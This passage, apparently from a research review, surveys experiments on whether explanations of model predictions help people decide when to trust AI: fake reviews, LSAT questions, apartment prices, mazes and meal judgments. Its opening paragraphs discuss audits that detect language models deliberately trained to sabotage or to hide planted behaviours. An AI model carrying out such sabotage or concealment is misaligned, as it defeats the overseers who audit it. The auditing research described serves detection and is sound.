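Most of these games contain only flawed models, so they don't penalize an auditor who always suspects something. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) also included sound models. A person working with an AI agent examined five models, identified the three that the experimenters had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and cleared the two harmless ones. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right one time in 32. But the experimenters had not trained the saboteurs to hide, so the task was much easier than *AuditBench*.

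Planted flaws may also differ from those that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of its internal activity, which could make tools that inspect this activity look better than they would on a flaw that developed gradually. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results depend heavily on how the experimenters trained the flaw into the model, and that nobody knows whether a tool's benefit carries over to natural behaviour.

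The opposite error is also possible, since an auditor can fail because the planted behaviour is too weak to find easily. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 *AuditBench* models against criteria fixed in advance. A model passed if it showed its behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the ordinary model Qwen3-14B. Only 7 passed. The success rates above come from the larger Llama versions, which all showed their behaviour more often than the original model did, though some only slightly.

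## Judging reviews and answering law-school questions with an explained prediction

Explanations may also help people decide, case by case, whether to accept a model's prediction. By 2020, several experiments had reported that they do, because people who saw a model's explained predictions did better than people working alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in nearly all of these experiments the model would have done better still without the people:

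| Task | People alone | Model alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting whether someone earns over $50,000 | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the nutrition of meals | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Predicting house prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

When a model is this much better than its users, accepting more of its predictions raises their accuracy even if they get no better at spotting errors. Suppose acceptance rises by δ on right and wrong predictions alike. In a task with two possible answers, joint accuracy then changes by

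a·δ − (1 − a)·δ = (2a − 1)·δ,

where a is the model's accuracy. With a model that is right 87% of the time, each extra point of blind acceptance adds 0.74 points of accuracy.

### A model no better than its users

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test cases on which the model and the people were about equally good, so that blind acceptance would gain little and each side could correct the other. Two tasks were to decide whether a review of a beer or a book was positive or negative. The third used questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, which have four options and require logical reasoning. (Researchers reused these questions in 2026 to test explanations by language models.)

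In pilot studies, people working alone scored 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on the LSAT. For each set of reviews, the researchers picked 50 unambiguous examples, 42 of which (84%) the model classified correctly. The model scored 65% on the 20 LSAT questions.

About 100 workers from Mechanical Turk took part in each condition. They learned after every answer whether it was right. For the reviews, they earned five cents per correct answer and a bonus for exceeding 90%, which they couldn't reach by accepting every prediction. The conditions were:

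- no model;
- the model's prediction and its confidence;
- one explained answer, which added highlights on the words that most supported the prediction;
- two explained answers, which also highlighted the words that supported the alternative;
- adaptive explanations, which covered one answer when the model was confident and two when it was unsure;
- adaptive explanations with phrases that a researcher had picked by hand.

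LIME generated the other highlights on reviews. No program could produce sensible explanations for the LSAT, so a researcher wrote a short argument for each answer option, using a test-preparation book for the correct ones.

On beer reviews, workers alone scored 82% and the model alone scored 84%. Workers who saw the model's predictions with confidence scores reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation for one answer reached 88%. On this and the other tasks, every group that had the model's help did better than either people or the model alone, a result called complementary performance. But no kind of explanation significantly improved on showing the confidence score alone.

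For beer reviews, the evidence against a benefit is strong. With about 100 workers per group, the effect of explaining one answer, estimated from the published averages and standard deviations, is between a loss of 2.5 points and a gain of 0.5. This range reflects only the variation between workers. They all judged the same 50 reviews, and the result might differ with other reviews or another model.

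### How the gains and losses cancelled

Bansal and colleagues found that one explained answer generally raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong. They published this split as a chart, but the joint-accuracy formula limits what the rates can have been. For beer reviews, 0.84·g + 0.16·r must equal 0.89 with confidence scores and 0.88 with one explained answer:

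| Agreement rate g | Recovery rate r needed for 89% | Recovery rate r needed for 88% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 31% | 25% |
| 97% | 47% | 41% |
| 94% | 63% | 57% |

The model was 84% accurate, and workers who saw its confidence scores reached 89%. To do so, they must have corrected at least 31% of its errors and accepted at least 87% of its correct predictions. Explanations could therefore raise the share of correct predictions that workers accepted only a little, while the share of errors they corrected had more room to fall. At 84% model accuracy, a 5.25-point drop in the share of errors corrected cancels a one-point rise in the share of correct predictions accepted.

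On book reviews, by contrast, explaining one answer raised people's accuracy on the model's errors by 5%. If that means percentage points, it adds 0.8 points to joint accuracy. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people found these errors easy to spot and so learned to rely on the model less. But each set of reviews contained only eight wrong predictions, so a few unusual reviews could produce a difference like this.

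The confidence score was also a hard baseline to beat. The model was right on 24 of the 25 reviews it was most confident about, and on 18 of the other 25. Suppose a worker accepted every confident prediction and judged the other reviews without help. With 82% accuracy on those, the average for people working alone, the worker would get 24 + 20.5 = 44.5 out of 50 right, or 89%. This is somewhat optimistic, since the uncertain reviews were probably harder than average, but it shows how much a person can gain from the confidence score alone.

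Adaptive explanations made workers less likely to accept uncertain predictions but didn't improve accuracy. A worker who doubts a prediction still has to find the right answer, and on the LSAT there are three others to choose from. Hand-picked phrases didn't improve accuracy either, although on beer reviews 70% of workers who saw them said the model's assistance was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score.

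Few workers seem to have used explanations to verify predictions. The researchers sorted 409 written descriptions of how people had used the model. In 138, people said they had used the explanations. Only 17 described checking the model's reasoning, while 29 described using the highlights to read faster.

### Knowing when to doubt the model

A person gains by overruling a prediction only if their own answer is more likely to be right. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an experiment where this was rarely the case. Participants predicted whether people in the 1994 American census data earned more than $50,000. They gave their own answer first, then saw the model's and chose between the two. The researchers drew the 40 cases evenly from five levels of model confidence, which lowered the model's accuracy to 75%. Participants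 alone were 65% accurate.

Some participants saw the model's confidence expressed as a frequency, such as "correct 8 times out of 10" on similar people. They switched to the model's answer much more often when its confidence was high. Participants without this information and a group that saw attributions for each prediction both switched about equally often at every confidence level. Neither confidence scores nor attributions raised accuracy.

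Confidence scores did not raise accuracy because the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for the participants. The model was more accurate than the participants at every confidence level, so they could not do better by relying on their own answers, even when the model was little better than guessing. In the beer reviews, however, people found some of the model's mistakes easy to correct.

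Zhang and colleagues also told some participants the person's marital status, which the model lacked. This made no significant difference to how often they switched. Marital status added little predictive information, since leaving it out lowered the model's accuracy only from 84% to 83%.

The result for attributions is weak evidence, because only nine people saw them and the two comparison groups had nine people each. An experiment that small could easily miss a moderate benefit. It does show that the attributions affected switching much less than the confidence scores did.

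### Fake hotel reviews

Explanations did raise accuracy in one of the earlier experiments that Bansal and colleagues criticised. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones that paid writers had invented. Each condition had 80 workers, who judged 20 reviews each:

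| What workers saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The model's prediction | 61.9% |
| The prediction and two similar reviews from the training data | 69.7% |
| The prediction and a heat map of the ten most important words | 72.5% |
| The prediction and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The heat map added 10.6 points to the accuracy of workers who saw only the prediction. One sentence about the model's accuracy added 12.7.

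Workers who saw the heat map followed 78.7% of the predictions. Together with their accuracy, this is enough to calculate how well they told right predictions from wrong ones. The model was 87% accurate and there were two possible answers, so

0.87·g + 0.13·r = 0.725 (accuracy)

0.87·g + 0.13·(1 − r) = 0.787 (share of predictions followed).

Workers accepted 79% of the right predictions and 74% of the wrong ones, a difference that Lai and Tan did not find statistically significant. Most of the benefit came from following a model that was much more accurate than they were.

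Lai and Tan also highlighted random words for one group of workers. These workers followed 73.4% of the predictions, significantly more than workers who saw no highlights. Other workers read a false statement that the model was only 50% accurate, but they still followed its predictions more often than workers who read nothing about its accuracy.

Workers did better with the real heat map than with the random one, so they may have learned something from the highlighted words. They had seen three practice reviews with the right answers, and one participant noticed that "my" was highlighted many times in the fake review. Even without predictions, workers who saw heat maps were slightly more accurate than those who saw only the reviews. Someone who hadn't known that fake reviews use "my" and "I" more often could learn this from the highlights, whereas a reader of beer reviews already knows that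 "delicious" is praise.

### What an ideal reasoner could learn

The two experiments differ in how much people had left to learn from an explanation. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo and colleagues use decision theory to make this idea precise. They start with a proof that an explanation cannot help an ideal reasoner. It rests on three premises:

1. A program computes the explanation z from the input x and the model's prediction ŷ.
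2. The reasoner already has x and ŷ.
3. The reasoner knows how often each combination of input, prediction, explanation and right answer occurs, makes no mistakes in calculation, and always chooses the answer with the highest expected score.

Since x and ŷ fully determine z, seeing z rules out no possibility that the reasoner had not already ruled out. If y is the right answer, then

P(y | x, ŷ, z) = P(y | x, ŷ).

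The same beliefs lead to the same choice. Writing S(...) for the highest expected score that anyone could reach with the information in the brackets,

S(x, ŷ, z) = S(x, ŷ).

The model computes ŷ from x, so an ideal reasoner who has all of the model's inputs gains nothing from the prediction either, and S(x, ŷ) = S(x). But in Lai and Tan's experiment, the prediction alone raised people's accuracy from 51.1% to 61.9%. Explanations could therefore still help people despite the proof, but any benefit must come from a way in which people differ from the ideal reasoner, or from information they lack.

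Guo and colleagues describe some of these differences. One person may take in the input imperfectly, for instance by overlooking a negative sentence in a long review, and a highlight could make that sentence easier to find. Another may have the right beliefs but choose carelessly, and an explanation might help them judge whether to trust the prediction. People who don't know how inputs and predictions relate to right answers cannot judge an explanation, so they can benefit only if it directly conveys how likely the prediction is to be right.

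### Information that people have not already used

To find out how much an explanation could add, Guo and colleagues compare several scores. The baseline is the best score from knowing only how common each answer is. The rational benchmark is S(x), the best score from the full input. Between them lies S(h), where h is the answer a person gives without the explanation. It is the score of an ideal reasoner who sees only that person's answers and knows how reliable they are. The human-complementary value of the explanation itself is

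S(h, z) − S(h).

Take 100 invented hotel reviews, of which 50 are fake. A reader judges 60 of them correctly, so S(h) = 60%. The explanation either highlights the word "my" or doesn't:

| Reader's answer | "My" highlighted | Fake reviews | Genuine reviews | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | Yes | 24 | 4 | Fake |
| Fake | No | 6 | 16 | Genuine |
| Genuine | Yes | 16 | 6 | Fake |
| Genuine | No | 4 | 24 | Genuine |

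Someone who gave the best answer in every row would get 24 + 16 + 16 + 24 = 80 reviews right. The highlights therefore have a human-complementary value of 20 points.

Now suppose the explanation highlights gushing phrases instead, and that the reader already calls a review fake exactly when it contains one. Someone using only these highlights could reach 60% accuracy, compared with 50% from guessing. Combining the highlights with the reader's own answers still allows only 60%, so their human-complementary value is zero for this reader, even though they are informative.

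People may also fail to notice when this has happened. WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, a November 2026 press release about research at MIT, reports that an AI assistant won't improve people's accuracy if they don't realise it is repeating what they already know, and that this misunderstanding can make the team worse. For example, a reader might think a review is 70% likely to be fake because of a gushing phrase. If a model flags the review because of the same phrase, and the reader treats this as independent evidence of equal strength, the reader will have learned nothing new but will raise the estimate to 84% (from odds of 7:3 to 49:9).

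### The two experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied this method to the data from both experiments. The effects below are changes in accuracy compared with workers who saw no explanation:

| Task | Explanation | Effect in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Heat map | +10 | 7 to 13 |
| | Similar reviews | +8 | 4 to 11 |
| | Random highlights | +7 | 3 to 10 |
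| Book reviews | One explained answer | +1 | 0 to 2 |
| | Two explained answers | 0 | −1 to 1 |
| | Adaptive | +1 | 0 to 2 |
| | Adaptive, hand-picked | 0 | −1 to 1 |
| Beer reviews | One explained answer | −1 | −2 to 0 |
| | Two explained answers | −2 | −3 to −1 |
| | Adaptive | −1 | −2 to 0 |
| | Adaptive, hand-picked | 0 | −1 to 1 |

For the hotel reviews, workers' answers without an explanation captured only about a fifth of the useful information in the text. Heat maps and similar reviews contained roughly 26% to 39% of what was missing. For beer and book reviews, the human-complementary value of explanations was close to zero except when one answer was explained on book reviews, the condition in which Bansal and colleagues found higher accuracy on the model's errors. Guo and colleagues conclude that researchers could have predicted the disappointing results for beer and book reviews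 before running the study.

The results with random highlights count against this account. Random highlights carry no information about whether a review is fake, yet they raised accuracy by 7 points, compared with 10 for the real heat map. Blind acceptance of more predictions could explain this difference of about 3 points. Workers followed 5.3 percentage points more of the predictions with the real heat map than with random highlights. If each of those points added 0.74 points of accuracy, the total gain would be 3.9 points. The heat maps contained information that people lacked, but there is little evidence that people used it.

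The benchmark is also an estimate. Almost every review is unique, so the researchers grouped similar texts and estimated how often the reviews in each group were fake. By their rounded figures, an ideal reader could detect nearly all the fakes, whereas the model detected 87%. If the benchmark is too high, the workers' share of the useful information looks smaller than it was. The original data also didn't include the explanations workers saw with the hotel reviews, so Guo and colleagues recreated them from Lai and Tan's description.

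### Accepting too much, or accepting the wrong cases

The share of a model's predictions that people accept is a poor measure of how well they choose which ones to accept. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) give the example of a model that is right in two thirds of cases and people who accept two thirds of its predictions. Their joint accuracy could be anything from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which predictions they accept. Yet researchers often describe results like those of Bansal and colleagues as overreliance and look for ways to make people accept fewer predictions.

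Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, distinguish following a model the wrong number of times from following it in the wrong cases. For example, a person and a model might disagree on ten cases with two possible answers, with the model right in six and the person right in four. A perfect judge would follow the model in those six and get all ten right. If the person instead follows the model seven times, in four of the cases where it is right and three where it is wrong, they get five right. Anyone who follows the model seven times can get at most nine right, so accepting one prediction too many loses one right answer, which is the reliance loss. The other four lost answers are the discrimination loss, which comes from choosing the wrong cases.

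In the LSAT data, workers accepted more predictions than an ideal judge would have, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of their loss came from accepting predictions in the wrong cases, which suggests that just making people more sceptical would not have helped much. Explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss. Guo and colleagues based their main estimate of the ideal judge on the answers to the same 20 questions, which exaggerates how well anyone could do on new ones. A more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

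They also found that Lai and Tan's experiment offered almost no chance of complementary performance, because even a perfect judge choosing between the worker's answer and the model's would have done only slightly better than the model alone.

### Where the premises fail

The first premise of the proof is that a program computes the explanation from the input and the prediction. The LSAT explanations don't satisfy this premise, because they were written by people who knew the correct answers. The argument for the right option came from a professional test-preparation book, while a researcher wrote the arguments for the wrong ones. If the professional arguments were more convincing, the explanations could have revealed some answers. Workers who saw the explanations still did no better than those who saw only confidence scores.

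The second premise, that the reasoner already has the input, fails when the model uses information its user can't see. A loan officer who sees only an applicant's name and a recommendation would learn something from an explanation that mentions two missed payments. When the person knows more than the model, an explanation still gives an ideal reasoner no new information, because the reasoner could compute it from the model's inputs, but S(x) has to include what the person knows. Guo and colleagues suggest testing for this private knowledge by checking whether people's answers beat the best score possible from the model's inputs alone.

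The third premise is the hardest to meet. The ideal reasoner knows how inputs, predictions and right answers are related in the setting where the model is used, but people who inspect a model are usually trying to find this out. The fruit packer can see the photograph of an apple on a blue tray and the prediction "bruised", but doesn't know that the model uses only the tray. A heat map that highlights the tray gives the packer new information, because the program computed it from the model's inner workings as well as the photograph. The proof assumes that those workings are fixed and that the reasoner already knows their consequences. It therefore applies much better to someone checking the hundredth prediction of a familiar model than to the researchers who first found the source tag on the horse pictures.

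The ideal reasoner also calculates without time or effort, but people need time to read an explanation or to solve the problem without one. Guo and colleagues argue that an explanation may help people make better use of what they already see or know, so they disagree with other researchers who argue that explanations help only when they let a person verify the answer.

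## The effort of checking a model, tested with apartment prices and mazes

Checking a prediction takes time and attention, and two sets of experiments on that effort had opposite results. Showing people the model's formula when they estimated apartment prices made them worse at correcting its large mistakes. But people looking for the way out of a large maze were less likely to accept a wrong exit if they were shown the model's path.

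### Apartment prices with a visible or a hidden formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 workers from Mechanical Turk. Participants estimated what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for, with help from a linear formula. The simpler of its two versions used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area:

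price = $350,000 · bathrooms + $1,000 · square feet − $260,000.

The other version added six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw how the formula produced each prediction, while others saw only the prediction. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the two versions gave the same rounded predictions on ordinary apartments. The groups therefore differed only in how the model was presented.

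In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated apartment prices, either without a model or with one that used two or eight features and whose workings were visible or hidden. They practised on ten apartments, learning the real price each time, and then estimated the prices of twelve new ones. For each new apartment, those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves.

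The last two apartments were meant to catch people who trusted the formula too much. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which had sold for $649,000 but which the two-feature formula valued at $1.19 million. The other was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula valued at about $1.5 million.

Participants who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's output most accurately. Those who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, even worse than those who saw no formula.

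Being able to predict the model's output did not make people follow it more closely. On the ten ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate on average than the participants, who would have done better by copying its predictions. Yet people who saw a two-feature formula strayed as far from the model's predictions as people whose model used eight features and a hidden formula.

For the invented apartment, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who did not. The result was less clear for the real apartment used as a trap. The groups moved about equally far from the model's prediction, but people who saw a formula gave estimates further from the sale price.

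The later experiments varied the procedure:

| Experiment | Following the model on ordinary apartments | Correcting it on odd apartments |
|---|---|---|
| New York prices (1,250 people) | No difference | Worse with a visible formula |
| Prices divided by ten, to match the rest of the country (750) | No difference | Worse with a visible formula |
| Own estimate before hearing of the model (999) | No difference | No difference |
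| No guessing of the model's output (800) | – | Worse with a visible formula, unless a message pointed out the oddity |

The first column compares the visible two-feature model with the hidden eight-feature one. The second compares visible formulas with hidden ones. For the first two experiments, the second column refers to the invented apartment.

The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's advice. If u₁ is a person's first estimate, u₂ the final one and m the model's prediction, the weight of advice is |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5. The weight of advice did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one.

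### Why seeing the formula made correction harder

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose two causes. One is anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, participants could still see their guess of the model's output when they estimated the price. Those who saw the simple formula had guessed correctly that the output would be very high. Those who did not see it guessed too low, apparently because they assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so the guess they could still see was a more sensible price.

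The other proposed cause is information overload. A screen full of coefficients may distract people from the strange fact that a one-bedroom apartment has three bathrooms.

The fourth experiment removed the guess, and people who saw the formula still did worse, so anchoring on the guess can't fully explain the result. Half the participants also saw a red warning about the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take it into account. With the warning, people corrected the model more, and those who saw the formula no longer did significantly worse than the rest.

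This fits the overload account, but it is also possible that participants who check the arithmetic and find no error may feel reassured about the price. Anyone can confirm that three bathrooms at $350,000 each come to $1.05 million. The mistake is the assumption that a third bathroom adds as much value to a one-bedroom apartment as the first. The message would counteract this false reassurance too, because it tells people where to look.

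The evidence about large mistakes comes from only three unusual apartments, two of them invented, and the formula overpriced all three for the same reason. Other kinds of mistakes might be easier to see in a formula. In practice, a program would have to detect unusual cases before it could warn anyone about them.

The visible formula helped the experimenters, who were experts, inspect the model as a whole. They could tell from the coefficient for bathrooms which apartments the model would overprice, and used this to design the traps. But seeing the formula made participants worse at checking individual cases.

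### Predicting the model and deciding well

Researchers often test an explanation by asking people to predict the model's output from it. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) examined whether success at this task predicts success in real decisions. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, each with a simulated model's judgment of whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. The model was right 75% of the time. One type of explanation showed four meals that the model classed as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised.

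In one experiment, 183 people predicted the model's answer. In another, 102 people judged the meals themselves, 65 of them with both types of explanation in turn:

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the model's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Correct decisions when the model was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the model was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Share who preferred it after predicting the model | 62% | 38% |
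| Share who preferred it after making decisions | 37% | 63% |

People caught more of the model's mistakes when they saw similar meals, but the prediction test missed this difference, which was the most important one. In one example, the model mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, which was easy to notice once pictures of fries appeared beside the churros. People who made decisions still preferred and trusted the lists more, so their opinions were also a poor guide to which explanations helped them catch mistakes.

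Buçinca and colleagues think the two tests gave different results because people have to study the explanation to predict the model's answer but can ignore it when judging a meal. Better performance when the model was wrong raised joint accuracy by about 3.75 points (a quarter of 15), and slightly worse performance when it was right lowered it by about 2.25. The experiment found no significant difference in overall accuracy.

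Explanations of either type raised people's accuracy from 68% with predictions alone to 74%, though only 19 people were in the prediction-only group. Even with explanations, people were no more accurate than the model.

### Mazes and the price of a check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice. People weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they stand to gain from it, and accept the model's answer when the effort isn't worthwhile. The paper sets this out in words, but a simple version in symbols makes the predictions easier to see. Let q be the chance that the model is wrong, B the value of avoiding an error and c the cost of a check that catches every error and leads to the right answer. Then a person should check if

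c < q·B.

Suppose an explanation lowers the cost of checking from c₀ to c₁. It changes what the person does only if

c₁ < q·B < c₀.

An explanation doesn't change whether people check the model if the task is so easy that they check without help (c₀ is already low enough), or if the explanation is so hard to read that they don't check even with it (c₁ is still too high). Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that both problems occurred in the experiments of Bansal and colleagues, where the reviews were easy to judge and the arguments about law-school questions were hard to follow.

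They tested the idea on mazes with four possible exits, only one of which was reachable. A simulated model suggested an exit and was right in 80% of cases, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot studies. The explanation was a line from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the line crossed a wall. Across five studies, 731 people took part:

| What the researchers varied | Result |
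|---|---|
| Size of the maze: 10×10, 25×25 or 50×50 squares | The line reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, with no clear effect in the others |
| Form of the explanation: a line, or written directions ("left, up, right...") | Less overreliance with the line, in medium and large mazes |
| Visibility of the error: the line turned blue after crossing a wall | No overreliance at all, among 15 people |
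| Bonus for each correct answer: 1 cent or 50 cents | Less overreliance with the larger bonus |
| Price of the explanation, in credits that participants could keep or give up | People gave up more credits for explanations in medium than in easy mazes, and more for lines than for written directions |

The incentive to check a model can be small. If a quarter of its suggestions are wrong, a perfect check adds an average of a quarter of the bonus, which is 12.5 cents for a 50-cent bonus and 0.25 cents for a 1-cent bonus. At the studies' usual rate of $4 for 20 minutes, those amounts equal the pay for about 38 seconds of work and less than one second. Crowd workers who earn little for a right answer may therefore rely on a model more than people with more at stake.

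The first study supports the theory less firmly than its summary suggests. In large mazes, the line lowered overreliance by 1.74 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, where zero means no effect (95% interval 0.89 to 2.76). In easy mazes, the estimated reduction was 0.16, but the interval ran from −1.68 to 2.17, so the effect could have been as large as in large mazes. The study did not compare the two effects directly. The finding that explanations can reduce overreliance in a hard task is firmer, because the study with bonuses found it too.

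Before using mazes, the team also ran two studies with questions about Wikipedia articles, described in an appendix, but stopped them early because the effects did not appear large. The researchers think that even the hard version, with five paragraphs to read, was too easy to skim, and many participants did report skimming or searching. That may be right, but they offered this explanation after seeing the results, and the theory's support still comes mainly from a task chosen to suit it.

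### Explanations that let people verify the answer

The line through the maze and the formula for apartment prices both show how a model reached its output, but only the line lets a person check whether the output is right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation leads to complementary performance only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer itself, not just the grounds for it.

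They compare such explanations to certificates in computer science. Deciding whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network, so that no two linked points match, can take exponentially long, but checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each link once. Similarly, finding a path through a maze requires a search, but checking a marked path only requires following it.

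If verification is perfect, the joint-accuracy formula becomes very simple. People accept every correct prediction (g = 1) and solve the remaining cases themselves with accuracy h, so

joint accuracy = a + (1 − a)·h.

Even a poor model is then useful. Fok and Weld imagine one that picks the right label for an image only 10% of the time. A person who is 80% accurate alone would be 82% accurate with its help (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80).

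A marked maze path comes close to this ideal only when it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, which proves that the exit is right. If the path crosses a wall, the person learns only that this route fails and still has to search for another.

A small change in the task can remove even that benefit. If people must find the nearest of three exits, a valid path to one exit doesn't show that the other two are farther away. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit.

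A heat map on an X-ray is much further from proving the model right. If a model reports lung cancer and the map highlights a spot in the lung, the doctor still has to judge whether the spot is cancer, which was the original task. If the map highlights a mark outside the lung, the patient may still have cancer. A heat map might save effort by drawing attention to a small spot that the doctor had overlooked and can recognise at once. How much it helps would depend on whether the spot is harder to find or to interpret.

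As evidence, they list 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation did not allow verification in 24 of them. In 21 of those 24, the person and model as a team did not outperform the better of the two alone. In the other three the team did, but it also did so when the person saw predictions and confidence scores without explanations. In the remaining five tasks, which include mazes, trivia and questions about Wikipedia, the explanation allowed verification and the team outperformed both the person and the model.

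The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. In many of the unsuccessful experiments, the model was also far better than the people, so they would have struggled to beat it with any explanation.

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) may be a counterexample. Its 26 participants predicted people's incomes from personal data and classified short biographies while thinking aloud. When they saw scores for the influence of each feature, their decisions did not improve and they relied on the model too much. Seeing two similar cases from the training data, with the model's predictions and the right answers, reduced overreliance and helped them do better than either they or the model did alone.

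Two similar people's incomes cannot prove what a third person earns, so on a strict reading of the thesis these explanations should have failed. Their success can fit a looser reading, because Fok and Weld regard verification as a matter of degree, and a model that was wrong about two similar people is less likely to be right about the third. The right answers also give participants new information, which Guo and colleagues say is one way an explanation can help.

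The study is small, and Chen and colleagues call its measurements exploratory. Thinking aloud may also have contributed. When Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people to talk through their decisions about meals, most preferred explanations that showed similar meals, as had people who predicted the model's answer. The researchers suspect that talking made the 11 participants study the explanations more closely.

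### Making people think first

If people skip checks because they take effort, a designer can make checking easier or make it harder to skip. Interventions that make it harder to skip are called cognitive forcing. The term comes from research on medical errors, where examples include checklists and a compulsory pause before a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 people on Mechanical Turk. Participants saw a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated model recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the results below combine them:

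| Picking the ingredient to replace | No model | Explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the model was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance and more than tripled the share of the model's mistakes that people corrected, but overall accuracy hardly changed. The model was right 75% of the time, so these averages imply that when it was right, people picked the right ingredient in about 72% of cases if they saw the explanation immediately, and in about 67% with forcing. This loss cancelled most of the gain on the cases where the model was wrong. People who had no model still did much better on those cases.

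Every group that had a model also saw explanations, so the study can't show whether forcing made people use the explanations. Someone who has already chosen an ingredient, or has had 30 seconds to think of one, might just trust the model less.

In the waiting version, a block of 13 meals included six and a half minutes of waiting, in a study that took 15 minutes on average.

The forcing designs may have made people like the system less, but this is less certain. People rated these designs as more complex, at 2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale. Ratings of trust and willingness to use the system were also slightly lower, but not significantly. There is stronger evidence that people who trusted and liked a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

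Forcing also helped some participants more than others. When the model was wrong, those who said they enjoy demanding thought got both the ingredient and its best replacement right 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without it. For the others, the rise from 3% to 6% was not statistically significant.

### How often people read explanations

Making people decide first doesn't guarantee that they read what they are shown next. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out. They made a first choice, saw a suggestion from a model that was right in 11 of 15 cases, and made a final choice. Some saw no explanation, while others saw each feature's influence as highlights in the data table, a bar chart or a text.

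To test attention, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the wrong answer. Of those who saw this explanation, 87% missed the instruction. The test was harsh because the case was the easiest of the set and the model agreed with every participant's first choice. But in 44.8% of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the model's suggestion and any explanation.

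People spent only about half as long on the model's suggestion when it matched their first choice as when it didn't. The cost-benefit model predicts this. People's first choices were right 65.5% of the time. If their mistakes were independent of the mistakes in the suggestions, a suggestion would be wrong in about 16% of the cases where it matched their choice and 41% of those where it didn't, so checking is much more useful when the two differ.

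Text held people's attention four times as long as a suggestion without an explanation, the bar chart about three times as long, and the highlights twice as long. Text and bar charts also made people more likely to switch to the model's answer after a disagreement, but not better at telling when it was right. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read text switched in 77% of cases where the model was right and 73% of cases where it was wrong. Overall, people's accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, just below the model's 73%.

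### Explaining only the difference

A shorter explanation that addresses what the person is likely to get wrong would take less effort to read. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tried this with exercise recommendations in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. A contrastive explanation gives the reasons for P rather than Q. Here P is the model's recommendation and Q is the answer a second model expects a typical person to give. If the system recommends swimming and most people would choose running, the explanation covers only how the two differ. A language model writes out these differences in sentences.

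In an experiment with 628 people, contrastive explanations improved participants' own skill at the task more than ordinary explanations did, and the decisions they made with the model's help were no less accurate. Predicting Q seems to matter, since participants learned somewhat less when the program chose Q at random, although the difference was only marginally significant.

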